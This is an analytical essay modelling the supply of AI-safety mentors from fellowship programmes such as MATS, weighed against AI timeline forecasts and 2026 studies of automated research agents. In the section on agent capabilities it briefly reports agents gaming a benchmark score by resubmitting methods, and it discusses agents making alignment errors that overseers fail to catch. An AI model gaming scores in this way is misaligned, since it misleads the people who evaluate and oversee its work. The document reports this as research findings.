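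### Why conversion matters more than speed

The table gives the doubling time in years for several conversion shares and two training lags, with k = 2 and μ = 0.1 throughout.

| Conversion share | Reproduction number | Three-year lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

With a 10% conversion share and a three-year lag, the doubling time is 10.7 years. Halving the lag cuts it to 8.9 years, while doubling the share cuts it to 4.5 and tripling the share to 3.2. Even if fellows could become mentors instantly, a 10% share would give a doubling time of 6.9 years.

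This is because a shorter lag makes fellows become mentors sooner but doesn't increase how many of them do. Today's new mentors would come from a more recent and slightly larger group of fellows. If the number of mentors doubles every 10.7 years, there were about 82% as many three years ago as there are now, and shortening the lag can recover only some of that missing 18%. A higher conversion share produces more mentors from every group, and those mentors then train more fellows.

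In this model, cutting the lag from three years to 18 months has about the same effect as raising the conversion share from 10% to 11.2%. In a cohort of 120 fellows, that increase in share would produce one or two more mentors.

Shortening the lag matters more when growth is already fast, because in that case there were far fewer mentors three years ago than there are now. With a 30% conversion share, halving the lag shortens the doubling time by about a quarter, compared with a sixth at 10%. The lag may also be easier to change than the conversion share. A programme can let a recent alumnus co-mentor next month, but nobody has shown how to double the share of alumni who want to mentor and are good at it.

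### Results for the likely ranges

Alumni careers suggest that a newcomer takes two to four years to become the main mentor of a full-time fellow. A reasonable guess is that 5% to 15% of fellows in the early MATS cohorts become mentors. The number of fellows per mentor per year is also uncertain, partly because mentors often share fellows and don't all take part in every cohort.

| Case | Conversion share | Fellows per mentor per year | Lag | Reproduction number | Result |
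|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 1.2 | 4 years | 0.6 | Halves in about 22 years |
| Middle | 10% | 2 | 3 years | 2 | Doubles in 10.7 years |
| Favourable | 15% | 3 | 2 years | 4.5 | Doubles in 3.4 years |
| Favourable, with mentors in every cohort | 15% | 6 | 2 years | 9 | Doubles in 2 years |

The cautious case uses the ratio MATS planned for summer 2026, 120 fellows to 100 mentors, and assumes each mentor takes part once a year. In the last case, each mentor takes two fellows in each of the three cohorts MATS now runs every year. Few people with another job could keep that up, since they would also be supervising fellows from earlier cohorts during their extensions.

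Most of the variation in growth comes from the share of fellows who become mentors and the number of fellows per mentor. With two fellows per mentor a year and a 10% share, lengthening the lag from two years to four raises the doubling time only from 9.5 years to 11.9. With a three-year lag, the number of mentors doesn't grow at a 5% share but doubles in about six years at 15%. At 3%, which the published evidence doesn't rule out, it would halve in about 20 years.

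The exit rate could matter just as much. If mentors stopped after an average of five years instead of ten, they would train half as many fellows, and the share of fellows who must become mentors to keep the number of mentors steady would rise from 5% to 10%.

Checking whether mentors are replacing themselves requires neither k nor μ. At a 10% conversion share, each mentor has to train ten fellows over a career to produce one successor. At 5% it takes 20, and at 15% about seven. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, or fewer than 4.5 fellows per mentor. At a 10% share, those mentors would so far have produced fewer than half the successors needed to replace them. But many of the mentors had only just started, and some also train people elsewhere.

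### Why a larger intake first makes the shortage worse

In the growth model, programmes admit only as many fellows as the mentors can take. A funder who wants faster growth might pay for more places than that.

Suppose a funder pays for 100 extra fellows a year, and each needs three years of supervision, first from a fellowship mentor and then usually from a team lead. After three years, there are 300 extra people to supervise, and none has become a mentor. If each mentor or team lead can supervise four people, those 300 need 75 supervisors.

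From then on, a 10% conversion share adds ten mentors a year. If they all stayed, there would be 75 after seven and a half years. But a tenth of the new mentors stop mentoring each year, so their number rises ever more slowly towards a limit of 100. It reaches 75 about 17 years after the expansion began. With a 30% share, 30 new mentors arrive each year and supply catches up after about six years.

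With a 5% conversion share, supply never catches up. The number of new mentors levels off at 50, who can supervise 200 people, so 100 people remain without supervision for as long as the expansion continues. The lowest conversion share that lets supply catch up here is 7.5%. In general, this minimum is the exit rate times the lag, divided by the number of people each mentor supervises.

Four people is also more than most mentors with another job would supervise if all four were new, full-time fellows. Four is plausible if some are in an extension or a job and need less help. At three people per mentor, the extra 300 would need 100 mentors, and a 10% share would never quite supply that many.

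Shortening the lag matters far more in this calculation than in the growth model, because the lag also sets how long each person needs supervision, including the 90% who never become mentors. A programme that helps fellows work unsupervised sooner therefore eases the shortage even if none of them become mentors. If trainees needed only 18 months, there would be 150 extra people to supervise instead of 300, and at a 10% conversion share supply would catch up in about six years instead of 17. That is almost the same gain as tripling the conversion share.

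Some fellows leave the field too early to need three years of supervision. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. If a quarter of the extra fellows left straight after a three-month programme, about 230 people would need supervision at any time, and the supply of mentors would catch up after roughly 12 years. But some of them might leave because nobody had time to supervise them, and losing them would then be a harm caused by the expansion.

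### Adding experienced recruits

Mentors can also come from outside. If s experienced people a year start mentoring without having been fellows, the equation becomes

dM/dt = p·k·M(t − τ) − μ·M(t) + s

Outside recruits are most valuable when alumni can't fully replace the mentors who leave. With a conversion share of 3%, two fellows per mentor each year and a 10% annual exit rate, the reproduction number is 0.6. Without recruits, the number of mentors slowly falls towards zero. Ten recruits a year would keep it at 250 in the long run. If no fellows became mentors, the same ten recruits would sustain only 100, so alumni account for the other 150.

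When the reproduction number is above one, recruiting a fixed number of outside mentors each year raises the number of mentors but not their long-run growth rate. Recruitment raises that rate only if it grows along with the field. If the field recruited one outside mentor each year for every ten it had, recruits would exactly replace the mentors who left, and the doubling time in the middle case would fall from 10.7 years to 5.2. That would be much harder with 1,000 mentors than with 100, since the field would have to find 100 suitable people a year rather than 10.

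The recruits also need time to learn the field, perhaps one to two and a half years if they already have research experience, so even this route would not add mentors immediately.

### What the growth of MATS shows

MATS had 7 mentors in summer 2022 and planned to have 100 in summer 2026. That is a fourteenfold rise in four years, or a doubling about once a year, which is much faster than any case in the table above. This growth alone does not prove that alumni add to the supply of mentors quickly.

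Alumni can't explain that growth. With k = 2, a 10% exit rate and a two-year lag, an annual doubling would require about 159% of fellows to become mentors. Early mentors had more than two fellows each, but even if each had trained eight a year, about 40% of fellows would have had to become mentors within two years and then train eight a year themselves.

Counting people directly leads to the same conclusion. About 300 fellows had taken part in MATS by the end of summer 2024, two years before the cohort with 100 mentors. If 5% to 15% of them became mentors, that would be 15 to 45 people, some of whom would have been mentoring elsewhere or taking that summer off. Alumni may well have filled a useful share of the 100 places, but probably not most of them.

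The mentors in MATS's first full-scale cohort came from existing organisations, including OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and EleutherAI. Since then, MATS has had far more mentor applicants than places, so the number of mentors has depended on both the number of places and the number of good mentors available.

Shared mentoring accounts for part of the recent rise. From the summer 2025 cohort at MATS to the one planned for summer 2026, the number of mentors rose by 75% and the number of fellows by only 22%. Over the full four years, the number of fellows per cohort doubled about every two years, half as fast as the number of mentors.

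MATS's growth shows that a programme can expand quickly by recruiting people who can already mentor. How long this growth can continue depends on how many such people remain, and the large surplus of applicants suggests that MATS is not yet close to running out of them. Their employers still have to find time for them to supervise junior staff.

### Keeping up with the field

The number of mentors can grow and still fall behind if the field grows faster. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, includes two counts by the same person. The first was about 400 people in AI safety in 2022. The second, from 2025, was the equivalent of 600 people working full-time on technical safety and 500 on other work, such as governance.

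Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year, but some of that is because the later count included organisations that the earlier one had missed. A curve fitted to the 2025 data gives 21% a year for technical staff. That figure could be too low, since the method assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the early numbers. The 2022 version used a more realistic assumption about how organisations grow and gave 28%. All of these figures miss many academics and others who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

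If technical staff grow by 21% a year, they double in a little over three and a half years. In the model's middle case, mentors would grow by less than 7% a year. After ten years there would be almost seven times as many staff but not quite twice as many mentors, so there would be about three and a half times as many staff per mentor as today.

To match 21% growth with two fellows a year and a three-year lag, about 26% of fellows would have to become mentors. Matching 40% growth would take about 60% of fellows. With three fellows a year and a two-year lag, a 14% share, which is just inside the likely range, would be enough for 21% growth. Alumni could therefore keep pace with the slowest of these growth estimates, but only if nearly everything went well.

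Not all of these staff need a mentor. Some are mentors who have become team leads, and more people can work alone as a field matures. The comparison matters most if growth comes mainly from juniors, and the fellowship figures suggest that much of the growth could.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows to finish in 2026, more than three times the 600 technical staff counted in 2025. It guesses that another several hundred people a year finish governance programmes. If the technical programmes stayed that size for three years and everyone needed supervision throughout, 6,000 to 7,500 people would need 1,500 to 1,900 supervisors with four people each.

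That is an upper limit, because some fellows do more than one fellowship, others take part alongside a degree or job, and many will leave. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the share of fellows who stay in the field is unlikely to be much above 80% across all programmes, and is probably lower for short or remote ones. But even if half left immediately, the rest would need roughly 750 to 950 supervisors, more than the entire technical staff in the 2025 count, including juniors.

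The headcount and the fellowship estimate may be based on different definitions of the field, and the headcount is a year older. Still, the gap is so large that most of the 2026 fellows are unlikely to get three years of close supervision inside AI safety. Many will have to learn elsewhere, for instance in a PhD or an engineering job. The conversion share across all fellowships is therefore probably lower than for the early MATS cohorts, who entered a smaller field from a selective programme.

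### Why more training need not create more senior posts

In the model, everyone who is ready and willing to mentor gets to do so. Universities show what can happen when senior posts are limited.

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) applies the reproduction number from the study of epidemics to professors. It estimates that an engineering professor in the United States produces 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professors stays the same, only one of those graduates can replace the professor, so only 12.8% of graduates can get an academic post.

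Their reproduction number counts everyone a professor trains. It corresponds to k/μ in the model, which is the number of fellows a mentor trains over a career and equals 20 under the assumptions here. If the number of mentoring posts never grew, only one fellow in 20 could get a post, however many were capable of mentoring.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. For each year they divided the number of new engineering PhDs by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by an average career of 20 years. The average was 8.1 PhDs per professor, so about one graduate in eight could get a tenure-track post. A graduate's chance of getting one fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and barely changed from then to 2021.

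These percentages come from a formula, not from tracking individual graduates. They are also a poor measure of how many graduates could have done the job. If every professor trained twice as many students and universities created no new posts, the share who became professors would halve even if the students were just as good. The conversion share would then depend on how many people the system trains, but the model treats it as a fixed input.

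A post in the magazine Discover objected that Larson and colleagues assumed every PhD graduate wants to be a professor. Many choose other careers, so a university system can train more than one PhD per professor without producing too many. Roy and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term career in academia. If engineers are similar, those who want an academic post have roughly a one in four chance or better of getting one. But some students may have given up on academia because they knew how few posts there were.

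The same objection applies to fellowships. Alumni who never mentor may still do excellent research, so their time wasn't necessarily wasted. A 5% conversion share means only that programmes can't rely on the other 95% to supervise the next group.

In *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018) simulated hiring with a limited number of faculty posts. Universities hire to replace professors who leave and to fill any new positions they create. A larger supply of PhDs gives them more candidates to choose from but doesn't create openings. If fellowships had a similar limit, the number of new mentors each year would be the number of alumni ready to mentor or the number of open mentor places, whichever is smaller.

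AI safety is less restricted than universities because a fellowship can add a mentor without creating a permanent post, and alumni can found organisations that need team leads. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that the number of organisations started each year is in the low tens. If 30 new organisations each created three team-lead posts, for example, there would be 90 posts, enough for about 4% of the technical fellows expected to finish in 2026. Growing organisations would add more posts, but experienced outsiders would also compete for them.

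So in AI safety, the limit is more likely to restrict the number of team leads than the number of fellowship mentors. A funder can add fellowship places within a year if good mentors are available, while an organisation needs money, projects and a reason to grow before it creates another team.

### What the model leaves out

Every mentor in the model is equally good, but MATS alumni generally got less from inexperienced ones. Fast growth makes inexperience common. If the number of mentors doubles every three years, at least half of them have been mentoring for less than three. If fellows of inexperienced mentors are less likely to become mentors themselves, growth slows. With a three-year lag and two fellows a year, a fall in the conversion share from 15% to 10% would lengthen the doubling time from about six years to nearly 11.

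The model also assumes that the share of fellows who become mentors doesn't depend on how many fellows each mentor has, though a mentor with twice as many fellows has less time for each. If doubling the number of fellows per mentor halved that share, growth wouldn't change. The study of mathematicians' students gives some reason to worry that heavier loads lower the share.

Mentors also vary widely around the average. If 10% of fellows become mentors, Neel Nanda's 60 or so fellows would yield about six new mentors, while someone who takes two fellows once would usually yield none. If a handful of people like Nanda train a large part of the next generation, the supply of mentors depends heavily on whether they keep mentoring.

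Using a single training lag for everyone barely changes the doubling time. If half of future mentors needed 18 months and the other half four and a half years, the number of mentors would double in 10.6 years instead of 10.7.

A more serious simplification is that the model holds every input constant. In the middle case, the number of mentors takes about a decade to double. In that time, funding could rise or collapse, and AI could change how many juniors organisations hire and how much help those juniors need.

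## Whether new mentors arrive before AI changes the work

Some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research within a year or two, in which case many of today's fellows will be ready to mentor only after the job has changed. But if the field stops training people now and those forecasts are wrong, it will be short of mentors for years.

### One fellow's calendar

A newcomer who starts a fellowship in January 2027 would finish the main programme around March, and an extension of 6 to 12 months would end between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. With a training lag of three years, this person would first mentor a fellow in January 2030, and that fellow would first mentor someone in January 2033. With a lag of 18 months, the two dates would be July 2028 and January 2030. Most newcomers would need longer than 18 months to become the main mentor of a full-time fellow, but 18 months is realistic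 for co-mentoring, or for someone who arrives with a doctorate.

The forecasts to compare with this timeline are far apart. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress.

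In late July 2026, users' combined forecasts on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

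The table shows how many people in the chain would have started mentoring by each date, beginning with the January 2027 fellow. The figures for 2047 and 2050 are as of the start of the year.

| Forecast or target | Published | Date of event | Mentors in the chain, three-year lag | Mentors in the chain, 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | 2027 | 0 | 0 |
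| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | September 2026 | March 2028 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | July 2026 | August 2028 | 0 | 1 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | July 2026 | October 2032 | 1 | 3 |
| AGI (superforecasters) | June 2026 | 2047 | 6 | 13 |
| AGI (expert panel) | June 2026 | 2050 | 7 | 15 |

These counts are generous because they include people who have only just started mentoring. The one mentor in the August 2028 row would have had about a month with a first fellow. A chain of successors also doesn't show how fast the total number of mentors grows. In the growth model's middle case, the field would have only about 45% more mentors by October 2032 than in January 2027.

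Anyone who will start mentoring before March 2028 has already begun training. They began by September 2026 if it takes 18 months to go from starting training to mentoring, or by March 2025 if it takes three years. If the early forecasts are right, a programme can add mentors in time only by helping alumni and current fellows start mentoring. MATS alone has more than 600 alumni.

### Different forecasts, different events

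The dates in the table belong to different events, and some of those events would leave mentors with plenty to do.

OpenAI's date is a target the company set for its own product. Fortune (2026) described the planned system as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still expects it to work under human supervision, so people would have to judge its choices.

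Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. Even then, people working alongside AI might still improve the results, at least for a while. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would leave much less for a human mentor to teach.

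The two Metaculus questions are about general ability, not whether AI can run a research programme. The expert panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over most safety research many years before it met that standard, so the six or seven generations in the table probably overstate the time available. The panel's median dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance.

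The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. Fellows who had started at MATS on 28 September were then in their seventh week.

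The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

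Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR also warned that its measure covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

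Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR, though not on the assessment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post, so her calculation and the AI Futures forecast shouldn't count as independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, still before the January 2027 fellow could mentor anyone, even with an 18-month lag.

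The Metaculus and expert panel figures predate METR's report, so they may have changed since. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though the forecasters think companies should. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A slowdown would give more alumni time to become mentors, but only if programmes kept training them.

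### Fewer junior jobs, and less practice

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer technical juniors starting at some point between late 2027 and late 2030. The January 2027 fellow would be looking for a job as that period began. The employers expected to want more people who have research taste and strategic judgement, work well with others, and can direct AI systems.

At the time, most technical organisations still preferred to hire iterators to run their experiments. But MATS told a reader that AI companies admitted AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The companies were starting to look for iterators with exceptional taste, or for people who could also create agendas. They said this before any of the 2026 models existed, so they may have overestimated or underestimated how fast the work would change.

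Many people also develop judgement in those junior jobs. A junior who runs experiments for a year learns what a broken result looks like and how long things take. They also see which of their manager's ideas fail, and can often work out why. The employer pays for the results and gets the training almost as a by-product. If an agent can produce the same results for much less, the employer has little reason to pay for that year, so the training disappears with the job. The shortage would appear several years later, when employers needed experienced team leads and few people had worked as juniors.

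AI could also speed up practice. If agents let a researcher learn in one month instead of six whether a research question was a good choice, the researcher would see 60 outcomes in five years, up from 10. But this helps only if junior researchers choose the questions themselves, predict the outcomes and work out why when a prediction fails. Someone who passes a manager's instructions to an agent and returns its output may learn very little, however many experiments the agent runs.

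Fellowships could therefore matter more as junior jobs disappear. Grants pay for most fellowship places, so a fellow's work doesn't have to be cheaper than an agent's. A programme can also ask fellows to do some work by hand to learn from it, which an employer with a deadline is less likely to do.

### What agents could do in 2026

Three pieces of evidence from 2026 help show which parts of research AI can already do. They differ mainly in how clearly people had defined the task in advance.

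In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents very clear tasks, each of which was to reduce one of ten known faults of language models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked the model's score on public benchmarks and tried again. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

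For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

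Another of their tests is more relevant to mentoring. They started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The human researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, about as long as many alumni take to become mentors, and a new mentor might also suggest a method to a fellow working on a well-defined problem. But all the agents had read a survey of published research, so the test shows only that one more human suggestion added little to what they already had.

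The study is good evidence that agents can carry out research when a reliable score exists, but much weaker evidence about their judgement, because people had already decided which faults mattered and which benchmarks measured them. Agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance.

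In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

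The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they gave up on these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected its drafts, it added caveats and narrowed its claims without rethinking the project. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

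Fellows have similar problems and also need a mentor to tell them when a test is too weak or when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether an hour with a supervisor would have rescued either paper. If it would have, one experienced person might be able to guide many agents, but agents that needed such help every day would overload that person as much as too many fellows overload a mentor.

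Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team were also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, as they disclose. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably don't come from one weak model. But AI is changing quickly, and by October Anthropic had finished training three newer models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express.

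OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' everyday work. In September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

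So even on tasks of less than a day, execution often still depended on people. The figure is less informative about judgement, because it counts both correcting an experiment's aim and fixing a small slip as interventions. It also covers only successful tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue. That could be because agents plan badly, or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

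OpenAI also reported that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, and that one team has stopped holding them. If agents can also help fellows with failed experiments, mentors and recent alumni will have fewer technical questions to answer and more time to discuss whether a project is worthwhile.

METR found something similar at Anthropic, where researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. In a post that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

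Automation could increase the need for judgement even if agents improve, because agents produce so much work for people to assess. Chen and colleagues made every agent write a short paper about its method, since people could not have checked all the methods by rerunning them. Those methods had scores, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents doing such tasks could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and everyone might wrongly conclude that a new system was safe.

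This is a reason to want more people with good judgement, but more mentors of the usual kind won't help much if even experts can't spot an error. The field would also need better ways of checking the work, and perhaps only its most experienced researchers can develop them.

### Research now or training

Senior researchers must split their time between their own research and training others. AI makes this harder because an experienced researcher can now direct several agents in the time it takes to supervise a fellow. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday, though a day of agent activity may be worth much less than a day of human work.

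If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the January 2027 fellow will not have mentored anyone by then. A senior researcher who is confident of that date should spend most of their time on work that would matter by then, such as testing current models or finding ways to check research done by AI. They might still help someone who is almost ready to lead, since a few weeks of advice could produce results within months.

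A rough calculation shows how much longer the field would need for training to be worthwhile. Suppose a fellow takes 20 hours of a mentor's time in the main programme and an average of 20 more during the extension. If 10% of fellows become mentors, each new mentor takes 400 hours of mentoring, or ten working weeks. If the lag is three years and human mentors remain useful for one year after that, the field gains about 46 weeks of an experienced person's time.

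On those figures, training is worthwhile if there is at least a 22% chance of that extra year. The threshold rises to about 43% if only 5% of fellows become mentors, or if half of the new mentors would have reached the same level without the fellowship. If both are true, it rises to 87%. Two useful years after the lag would halve each threshold. The calculation treats an hour of senior research today as equal to an hour in 2030, but an hour today could be worth much more if the most important decisions about AI come soon.

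Suppose someone thinks AI Futures and the slower forecasters are equally likely to be right. They might put the chance that human mentors are still useful throughout 2030 at 10% if AI Futures is right and 80% if the slower forecasters are. The overall chance would then be 45%, well above the lowest threshold and well below the highest. People with the same view of AI could therefore disagree about training because they disagree about how many alumni become mentors.

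The calculation leaves out the research that fellows do while they train. This matters because a fellow can produce results within months, before most of the dates in the table. Chen Yueh-Han, the first author of the study of automated researchers, was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Most fellows in MATS's 2024 extension also published their research. If a fellow's research makes up for half the time their mentor spends on them, the net mentor time needed for training falls by half, and so does each threshold. If it makes up for all of that time, training a future mentor takes no net mentor time.

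Fellows usually slow down their mentors' projects, and AI may reduce the value of what fellows contribute. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for its experiments. Fellows who mainly run experiments that somebody else designed will find it hard to compete with agents, but those who can direct agents and notice when the agents' results are wrong may contribute more than fellows used to.

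It can make sense for the field to divide senior researchers' time between research and training. Putting all of a researcher's time into the activity with the higher expected value would be best if every hour were equally useful, but the first hour a week with a fellow may prevent months of wasted work, while a fifth hour adds much less. The right split also differs between researchers. Someone like Neel Nanda, who can teach 30 people at once, gives up less research for each person trained than someone who has to teach them one at a time. A few researchers may be working on problems that nobody else can solve in the time available, so it can make sense for them to do no training at all.

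Uncertainty about timing is another reason for a mixture. With three cohorts a year, MATS can adjust its intake every few months as forecasts change. But if a programme cancelled its 2027 cohorts and AI progress turned out to be slow, then with a three-year lag it would have fewer new mentors in 2030, and reopening in 2028 would not produce more until 2031.
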